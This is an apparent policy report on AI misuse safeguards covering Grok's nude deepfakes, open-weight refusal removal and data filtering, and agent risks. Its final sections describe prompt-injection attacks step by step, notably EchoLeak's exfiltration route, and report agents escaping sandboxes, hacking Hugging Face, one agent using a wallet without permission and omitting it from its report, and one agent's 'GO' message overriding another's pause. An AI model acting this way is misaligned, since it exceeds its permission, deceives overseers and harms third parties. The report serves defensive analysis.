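Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined the three annual risk reports that X had produced under European law. None of them assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

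### Four changes in two weeks

X first warned users, then restricted who could use the image tools, and only then restricted what images users could make with them.

| When | Change | Group | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January | Threat to suspend accounts and report users to the police | Account | The image is already public when the company acts |
| 9 January | Image tools on X for paying users only | Account | Paying users could make the same requests |
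| 14 January | Block on editing real people into revealing clothes | System | Grok's separate app and website, according to Virginia |
| Mid-January | Block on "undressing" edits in countries where they are illegal | System | Users in other countries, wherever the person in the photograph lives |

Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* reports the threat of suspensions, and IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports the block by country.

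Several tests found that Grok could still make such images. Reuters found that it produced sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The classifiers in Karne's study struggled with requests that only implied their aim, but in Reuters' tests the users typed the evidence of harm into the request, so a filter didn't need to infer it.

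In March, Offlimits, a Dutch centre that monitors online abuse, took xAI to court and used Grok to make a video of a nude person shortly before the hearing. Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI’s Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images* reports that xAI told the court it had taken measures but did not persuade the judges. One video proves that the block could fail, but not how often it did. The Reuters test also doesn't measure how much the January changes reduced the number of sexualised images. Repeating the CCDH's random sample a month later would have given a much better estimate.

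### Why a paywall doesn't filter images

A paywall gives the company a user's card details and usually their name. That makes a ban harder to evade and gives the police someone to look for, and some people will behave better if they know the company can identify them. However, the payment software doesn't check the photograph or the request, so a subscriber who asks Grok to undress a classmate gets the same response as before the paywall.

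The number of images can still fall, because fewer people have the tool. If subscribers had been making 20% of the harmful images, restricting the tool to them would remove up to 80%, but the reduction would shrink as other users subscribed to get the feature back. The company would also earn money from each new subscriber. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the paywall "simply made that generation [of images] profitable".

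Unlike trusted access, xAI's paywall checked only whether someone could pay, and no purpose would justify undressing a stranger anyway.

Identifying users helps afterwards only if the company passes on what it knows. Dupré reports that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children has said xAI almost always leaves out key information when it reports child abuse images. As a result, more than 90% of xAI's reports were useless. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, the first such case according to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026). By late November it had brought at least three federal lawsuits against users. A handful of lawsuits is a weak deterrent against millions of images, though a few well-publicised convictions might be a stronger one.

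### The person in the photograph

Someone whose photograph a stranger alters with Grok may never have used Grok or agreed to its terms. That person has no setting to turn on, and may not find out until other people have seen the image. By contrast, the safeguards OpenAI added after Adam Raine's death, such as parental controls and a trusted contact, work through the user's own account.

Only the person in the photograph can say whether they consented. A provider can take the user's word for it, ask that person, or refuse. Taking the user's word doesn't protect the person pictured, and asking them is impractical for a tool that answers within seconds. If the provider refuses by default, an adult who wants a revealing picture of themselves won't get one, but this mistake is minor compared with publishing a sexual image of someone who never agreed to it. A provider therefore has far more reason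 to accept false alarms here than in a biology filter, which can hold up medical research if it blocks too much.

Blocks by country can also fail to protect the victim, because they depend on where the user is and the victim may live anywhere. A user in a country without a relevant law could have Grok undress a woman in Amsterdam, and her friends could see the result on X. Laws can also change before the blocks are updated. In Britain, sharing an intimate image without consent was already illegal in January, but creating one became an offence only on 6 February.

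The Dutch court's order forbade Grok to undress people who live in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. A block based on the user's location can't meet such an order, because a user elsewhere could still upload a photo of someone who lives there. Offlimits (2026), which won the case, argues that Grok can no longer offer the function anywhere in the world because it doesn't check where the people in its images live.

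### A check before posting

With most tools, someone who makes an image has to save it and upload it to a website before others can see it. That takes effort and gives the website a chance to check the file. On X, the Grok account made the image and published it in one step. The same group of companies controlled both the image generation and the publishing, so it could have put a check between them.

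At that point X could also see which account had posted the original photograph and which was asking for the change, information that an ordinary image generator lacks. If the accounts were different, X had no reason to assume consent and could have blocked the edit, shown the result only to the requester or held it for review. This rule would sometimes fail, because people post pictures of their friends and former partners. Still, it would have stopped strangers from replying to a woman's photograph with a request to undress her, without needing a classifier to interpret the request.

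Keeping the image private would have spared the person in it public humiliation, but the image would still exist and the requester could post it elsewhere. Possessing a sexual image of a child is illegal in Britain, so hiding it from other users isn't enough. A safeguard that acts when an image is posted can therefore supplement a block on generating it but can't replace that block.

X could also have removed the images faster. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still viewable on X on 15 January. The sample ended on 8 January, so those images had been up for at least a week. One was an altered version of a child's "before-school selfie". Even after X removed a post, the image file stayed on its servers, and anyone with the file's direct address could open it.

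### OpenAI's measures against child abuse images

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* says the company compares uploads with the digital fingerprints of known illegal sexual images of children. It also runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, to find illegal images that nobody has catalogued yet. OpenAI immediately bans the accounts involved and reports both uploads and requests to the National Center. Its staff investigate further if there is evidence that abuse is continuing.

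Much of this would have done little about the images on X. The photographs that users gave Grok were often ordinary, such as a selfie taken before school, so they would match no fingerprint and contain nothing for an abuse-image classifier to flag. The danger lay in the request and the finished picture, so OpenAI's checks on what goes into its image generator and what comes out are much better suited to this kind of misuse.

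Reporting requests as well as uploads helps because it includes attempts that the model refuses. If a company reports only finished images, its reports leave out more of the people who try to make such images as its filters improve. Two state attorneys general who advised on OpenAI's child-safety proposals similarly argued for combining several safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* quotes them as wanting "detection, refusal mechanisms, human oversight, and continuous adaptation".

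However, about 99% of the sexualised images in the CCDH's sample did not appear to show children. Fingerprint lists and reports to the National Center are meant to protect children, so adults depend much more on the provider's decision to refuse. OpenAI also has a simpler problem than xAI had, because ChatGPT doesn't publish its pictures on a social network.

### Regulators and courts

British law treats making an image separately from sharing it, although Grok did both at once. Ofcom (2026) said in February that the Online Safety Act covers images shared on X, but that the regulator could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. If X had kept the images out of public view, Ofcom might have been unable to act on much of the problem.

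Ofcom audited Grok in February and March using accounts it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, says the case now focuses on illegal content. Ofcom has not yet reached a provisional finding on it. The regulator can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

The European Union opened its own case on 26 January to determine whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the network, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). This is a good question because separating generation from posting would have been easiest before the launch. The case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote that failing to enforce the law here would cast doubt on its use against less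 clear-cut harms.

The Amsterdam court moved faster, and its preliminary injunction of 26 March also bars X from offering Grok on its platform as long as people can misuse it in this way, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. For a company of this size, the ban is probably a greater threat than the penalty.

In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 under consumer protection laws. Like the states' cases against OpenAI, these suits depend largely on what the company told the public. Virginia alleges that X's statements in January about its new limits were false or misleading, because users could still make the images in Grok's app and on its website. SpaceXSI says it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". People are also suing over childhood photographs in which Grok allegedly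 undressed them (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*).

On 2 December, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Providers must have adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, before they can sell systems that can make such material in the EU (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

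NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect. A regulator can put more pressure on X, which has offices and advertisers, than on an anonymous website, particularly one that runs a model anyone can download.

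## Open-weight models: what remains after the weights are published

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. An anonymous "nudification" website, for example, can do this without the developer's help. The developer doesn't see the requests sent to these copies, so it can't filter them or ban the people who send them.

A developer also can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI couldn't do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

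| Safeguard | What happens to it when the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Choice of training data | It stays in the weights, but users can teach the model the missing material or paste it into a prompt |
| Refusal training, safe completions | They stay until someone trains or edits them away |
| System prompt, classifiers, activation probes | Whoever runs the model decides whether to use them |
| Tool permissions, sandbox | Whoever runs the model sets them |
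| Rate limits, monitoring, bans, reports to the police | Only a company that hosts the model for others can apply them |
| Trusted access | It ends, because everyone has the same weights |
| Usage policy | It becomes a licence, which the developer can enforce only against people it can find |
| Delayed release | It works until publication, and the developer can't reinstate it |

The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company's servers. The host sees the requests and can run the same filters and account checks as OpenAI. But a customer who dislikes the filters can move to another host or rent machines to run the model on. The licence has a similar weakness, since the owner of an anonymous website has little reason to obey it, unlike a business with an office and a reputation.

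### How long refusals last

Refusals are easy to remove. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can undo the best safety training within dozens of further training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. Researchers have developed methods to resist this, and often report that these methods withstand thousands of harmful examples. But when other teams attack them, the best hold out for only several hundred steps.

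Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that training on common, harmless data can have this effect. A clinic that adapts a model to its own paperwork could make it less safe without knowing it.

Tse and colleagues work at Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, and at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. They argue that the danger of misuse of the largest open models comes mostly from well-resourced groups, because altering and running such models takes skill and computing power. But they acknowledge that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else. An ordinary user then has to pay only for running the model. People have already published thousands of text models with their safeguards stripped in this way.

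Some attackers edit the weights directly, without further training. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, tried to make refusals harder to find and remove from two older, small models. An attack lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal score, which is higher when the model refuses more, from 10.0 to 5.7. With the defence, the score fell from 10.2 to 7.8, so the defence prevented a little under half of the loss.

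The defence helped Gemma-2-9B more, which fell to −1.3 instead of −16.0, but the model's accuracy on a mathematics test dropped from 56% to 34%, a loss few developers would accept. Truong tested only this kind of editing, so ordinary retraining might still remove the protected refusals. The defence is also useless if the developer has already published an unprotected copy.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

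Because refusals are so easy to remove, the released model's refusal rate is a poor measure of what a determined user could get from it. OpenAI therefore attacked gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025, training a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). It assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

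The altered model refused nearly 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. On one set of questions about biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because of how the altered version compared with models people could already use. OpenAI compared it with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" level of risk. Altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. In SecureBio's tests it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1, an open model. Extra training barely improved its hacking. The model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor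 use of time.

These results support OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated what gpt-oss added. But they also warn that judging each release against existing models can allow a long series of small increases in risk. If every new release may be three points more dangerous than the last, ten releases can add 30 points without any of them failing the test.

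Few other developers have reported such a test. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of open models from 2025, and only OpenAI's described tests of a deliberately altered model. None mentioned training the model to resist alteration or releasing it in stages. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in three sentences or fewer. Developers may do more than they report, but outsiders can't assume that they do.

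### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing knowledge from a finished model is hard, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep it out from the start. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). A keyword search cleared more than 90% of the documents. In the strictest version, the team discarded all the others, including many harmless ones. In another, they used a classifier to restore some of them for the last phase of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on subjects other than biology.

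The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on relevant scientific text. The models resisted this for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose protections were added only after training. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly weakened those protections, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

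Such an attack needs little computing power. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material is harder to get. The public research collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But they acknowledge that the link between that effort and an attack's success is poorly understood.

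The filtered models could still make good use of the missing facts when the prompt contained them, and an agent with a search tool can find passages that supply such facts by itself. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous material, prevented the models from using these passages. No combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the passage may gain little from the model. That is true of a single fact, but a model that can combine dozens of papers into a plan would still help considerably.

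Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than tendencies. Other teams removed toxic text, but their models did not reliably resist producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method but no rare knowledge to write an insult.

Filtering only part of the relevant data out of a model's training may achieve nothing. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found no clear effect, perhaps because the remaining half contained the same facts.

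Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put some of the removed text to use. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered data, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. In its simplest form, that step is:

*θ* ← *θ* + *cη*∇*ℓ*(*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *ℓ* for the model's error on medical text, *η* for the usual step size and *c* for the suppression strength. Ordinary training subtracts the last term to reduce the error, but this step adds it. Glarou and Jaggi then measured how much medical text each model needed to predict medical papers as well as a model trained on everything.

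| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2,090,000 | 20 |

The suppressed models were somewhat worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine, but lost little elsewhere. The growing ratio is encouraging because commercial models are far larger, though nobody knows whether the trend continues to that size. But the absolute amounts are small. Two million tokens is about twenty books of text, and the largest model protected by filtering alone needed only about one.

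O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood about 3,000 times as much text as that, but the models, subjects and tests all differed. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that require particular facts, whereas a model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their vocabulary and style. A developer's claim that its filtering withstands a certain amount of retraining therefore means little unless the developer also describes the test.

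### "Nudify" tools and the companies around them

People have already used altered open models to harm others, most clearly by making sexual images. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied reported incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* and found that where the "nudify" tool was known, it was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Grok, a closed model, also produced sexualised images in enormous numbers, but a Dutch court could order its owner to stop.

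Filtering the training data would probably protect less against nude deepfakes than against biological misuse. O'Brien and colleagues hope filtering will work because material for retraining is hard to collect, but nude pictures of adults are easy to find. Casper and colleagues checked the reports of six image and video models, most of which other researchers have linked to deepfakes, and only two mentioned choosing training data for safety.

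A typical tool might start when someone alters an open image model and uploads the new version to a hosting site. Someone else then builds an app or website around it and charges customers, who upload photographs and share the results. The original developer is not involved after the first download, but most later steps depend on another company.

| Outside point | What it can see | What it can do | How people can avoid it |
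|---|---|---|---|
| Site that hosts models | The altered model and its description | Remove it | Upload it elsewhere or under another name |
| App store | The app and its listing | Reject or remove the app | Run a website instead |
| Payment firm | The seller's account and business | Stop card payments | Open a new account, use other payment methods or charge nothing |
| Social platform | Advertisements, links and posted images | Reject advertisements, remove images, ban accounts | Share images in private messages |
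| Police and courts | Complaints, seized devices, company records | Punish makers, sellers and users | Stay anonymous or operate from another country |

Casper and colleagues write that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. People constantly upload new models, and testing each one takes computing power. Removing a model makes it harder for new users to find but doesn't delete the copies people already have.

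The law's effect is also still unclear. Nearly all the most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect, but one day is too short to judge it. Visits to these sites and reports from victims over the following months would be a better measure.

The effect of action by app stores and payment firms is harder to judge, because counts of removed apps or closed accounts, like a provider's count of bans, don't show how many tools remain or how quickly the sellers return. Payment firms have one advantage over hosting sites, because sellers need longer to replace lost income than to replace a deleted model with a copy, which takes minutes.

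This pressure on sellers doesn't affect someone who runs an altered model at home for free. The only remaining checks are criminal law and the platform where that person posts the image. A closed service can help the platform by adding a hidden mark to every image it makes, but Tse and colleagues note that people who run open models themselves can leave such marks out or remove them. In Britain, creating an intimate image without consent is an offence even if nobody shares it, but the police usually have to learn that the image exists before they can act.

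### The case for publishing weights

Open models have large benefits, some of them for safety. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that openness lets outsiders examine a model, lets communities adapt its safeguards to their own languages and cultures, and spares developers from unexpected changes to a model they depend on. The paper grew out of a meeting of more than 45 experts held by Mozilla and Columbia University, and its co-authors include staff of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models.

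The argument that open weights allow outside scrutiny is well supported. Google had published Gemma's weights, so Karne could trace why the model refused a blunt request but answered a softer one. By contrast, SecureBio could test GPT-6.2 Astra with its filters off only because OpenAI agreed. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered models, so anyone who doubts their results can check them by attacking the models.

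Developers of open models, including Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, have also published safety filters that anyone can add to a product. These help a small company that wants to protect its users, but they don't stop someone who wants an unfiltered model. The filters also vary in quality, as Karne's tests of public classifiers showed. François and colleagues list gaps, including too few safety tests for images and for languages other than English.

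Supporters of open models also compare them with security tools, which experts have long shared freely because defenders gain more than attackers, many of whom would get such tools anyway. This reasoning is persuasive when a similar model is already available, but less so for the first open model with a new dangerous ability, because attackers could not already download an equivalent. Openness also lets hospitals and other organisations with sensitive records run a model on their own premises and send nothing to a provider.

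### How far open models trail closed ones

The time open models take to catch up with closed ones limits how long a closed provider's safeguards can keep a dangerous ability out of reach. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months in October, with Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

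AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months in its cybersecurity tests of two slightly older models. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the small difference between their estimates may mean nothing.

GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026 with restrictions on its hacking abilities. If open models remain six or seven months behind, one would match those abilities in March or April 2027. OpenAI's filters and identity checks would then no longer keep the abilities from anyone able to run the open model, although they would have given defenders half a year to prepare.

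The developer of an open model can gain some time by releasing it in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. During the earlier stages, Z.AI could still monitor how people used the model and change its safeguards.

On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Firefox's developers had already published the repaired code, which showed where the flaws were. The model succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Z.AI can't ban someone who does this with a downloaded copy, but Firefox's developers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

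## Agents: hidden instructions and actions beyond set limits

An AI agent can do harm even when its user asks for nothing wrong. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the morning's e-mail, and a stranger has sent a message instructing the assistant to look up the company's confidential plans and send them to an outside address. If the assistant does so, a misuse classifier may flag nothing, because the employee's request is harmless and the summary looks ordinary. The provider can't ban the stranger either, because the stranger never had an account.

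This kind of prompt injection is called indirect because the instructions don't come from the user. It works because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's e-mail as one stretch of text. Databases are open to a similar attack, which programmers can stop by checking that each input has the expected form. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that such checks don't work for ordinary language, which is too flexible.

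### From an outsider's e-mail to a company's files

EchoLeak was a flaw that could have let an attacker take data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search its user's e-mail and company files. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. Microsoft said there was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

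The attack began with an e-mail to an employee that contained instructions for Copilot. The instructions took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the e-mail along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything.

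Microsoft had safeguards at three points on this route, and the attack got past them all.

| Step | Safeguard in place | Why it failed | What could close the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The e-mail reaches Copilot | Classifier for injected instructions | The e-mail read like a request to a human colleague | Keep outside e-mail out of answers about internal files |
| Copilot writes its answer | Filter that removes outside links | It missed one way of writing them | Remove every outside link and image |
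| The employee's software loads the image | List of approved websites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch pages from other sites | Approve only services that can't pass data on |

The classifier and the link filter both had to recognise malicious content that an attacker could write in many ways. The list of approved websites was a stronger design because it blocked all other sites by default, but one service on the list could contact any site.

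Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips such links and images from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some answers. Excluding those messages blocks the attack much earlier, but an assistant that ignores outside e-mail can't tell a salesperson what a client wrote this morning.

### Injections that did damage

In 2026 attackers used prompt injection against deployed products. Cline, which makes a coding agent, used a bot built on Claude to sort problem reports on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In its *Postmortem* (2026), Cline acknowledges that any GitHub user could reach this bot, which could run commands. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown person reportedly combined prompt injection with a weakness in Cline's build process to obtain credentials for publishing its software.

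On 17 February that person released an unauthorised version of Cline's program, which also installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of developers who updated. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that user data had leaked.

According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a researcher reported the original flaw on 1 January and disclosed it publicly on 9 February. Cline fixed it within 30 minutes of the disclosure but left one publishing credential valid, and the attacker used it eight days later. A bot that sorts problem reports has little need to run commands. If Cline's bot had been unable to run them, the injection would probably only have caused some reports to be sorted badly.

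OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) records another attack, in which someone on X used a message in Morse code to get two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer cryptocurrency worth $150,000–200,000. A filter that looks for suspicious English could easily miss Morse code, which a capable model can read. Giskard (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI, reports that about 80% of the money came back, but only after the currency's community tracked down the attacker.

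### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Providers train their models to treat what they read as information rather than orders, and the results have improved quickly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the provider's instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time, compared with 3.77% for indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material the model reads. Against the later GPT-6 Astra, 0.21% of indirect attacks succeeded.

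Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a test by the security company Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card, notes a further improvement.

Astra's result probably overstates its resistance to human attackers. OpenAI wrote the test attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and used the same approach to train the model. Someone who attacks differently may succeed more often.

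Even a failure rate of 0.21% is high for a system that reads e-mail, because an attacker can easily send more messages. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 19% in 100 attempts and 88% in 1,000. Real attempts are less independent, since a wording that fails once will often fail again. But an attacker can also test wordings on a private account and send only the one that worked.

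### Separating text, limiting tools and asking the user

EchoLeak needed untrusted text, private data and a way to send the data out, all in the same session. Removing any one of them would have prevented the leak, whatever instructions the e-mail contained for Copilot. Many assistants don't need all three. A travel-booking assistant, for example, has to read unfamiliar websites and send forms, but it doesn't need the company's files.

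When an assistant does need private data, its developer can try to separate instructions from the material the assistant reads. Reddy and Gujral suggest putting tags around outside text and telling the model not to follow commands inside them. This is easy to do, but it works only if the model follows that instruction, so it has the same weakness as training. A stricter design would use two copies of the model. One reads a stranger's e-mail and can return only a date and a yes or no, while the other has access to the calendar and never receives the e-mail. The stranger could still cause a wrong appointment but couldn't get the second copy to search the company's files.

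Developers can also have the user confirm risky steps. This works well for a payment, because most people would notice a strange recipient or amount. It would have worked badly against EchoLeak, where the user might have been asked whether to load an image from a Microsoft address. People also stop reading such questions when they answer dozens a day. OpenAI's Auto-Review has a second model check risky actions, so users get fewer questions, but the second model may misjudge the same actions as the first.

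A sandbox limits the damage if the other safeguards fail, but most useful sandboxes have some connection to the outside, if only to install software.

### The July 2026 escape

An agent can also exceed its limits without any attacker. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI model working on a cryptocurrency trading app needed tokens to pay fees on a test network. After failing to get free ones, it used a wallet without permission (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*). The tokens had little real value. More worryingly, the model left the spending out of its report (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*).

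The following month, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems while looking for answers to a test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the test, ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks that require a model to find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service. They exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, and used the service to leave messages for one another.

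The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers. Between 10 and 13 July they used passwords exposed online, together with further unknown flaws, to run code on dozens of its servers and download four private code repositories. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

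Hard tasks drove much of this behaviour. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They kept going because the published version of the test also checks how a model got its answer. OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

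OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an exchange between agents that closely resembles a prompt injection. One agent wrote in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent took as authorisation to continue. Other agents read the same message board and refused to take part. Training had evidently given the agents some sense of the limits, but a message from another agent could sometimes override it.

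### Safeguards that only the products had

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had reduced the models' refusals and left out its cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. This explains only some of the missing safeguards.

| Safeguard | Where OpenAI normally used it | In the July tests | Could the test have kept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained cyber refusals | Public models | Reduced | No, the models might have refused the tasks |
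| Classifiers against cyber misuse | Public products | Off | No, they would have blocked the tasks |
| System prompt about staying within bounds | Public products | A shorter, general prompt | Probably |
| Auto-Review of risky actions | Codex | Absent | Probably, if it blocked only actions outside the task |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Many training runs and most internal coding work | Absent | Yes, a monitor can watch without interfering |

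A company can easily end up with this gap because it worries about misuse by customers but trusts its own staff, so filters against bad requests seem less necessary for internal use. In July, however, the danger came from the model. A model under development is often more capable than the public one and less thoroughly trained to behave.

OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. Similarly, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt than with no system prompt.

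A hundredfold reduction may still be too small for a large experiment. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, but if one run in ten went wrong before and one in a thousand afterwards, a test with 1,000 independent runs would still have a 63% chance of at least one bad run. In July the agents shared what they found, so one agent's discovery could be enough for many.

OpenAI also says the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had tuned the monitoring in its investigation to catch the behaviour it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch other kinds of escape.

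### Alerts that didn't stop the tests

OpenAI had several warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

The shared service failed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The people leading the response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after another alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. A more sensitive detector would have made little difference in June, because staff had already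 identified the activity and judged that it could continue.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, according to *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026). The company rebuilt its sandboxes, removed the shared service from the research environment, and put two separate layers of network controls around risky code. It also required monitoring of written reasoning when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

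OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts may matter most. The company now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, work continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have met the new standard on 20 September, when it took more than two hours to stop the agent that had escaped during training.

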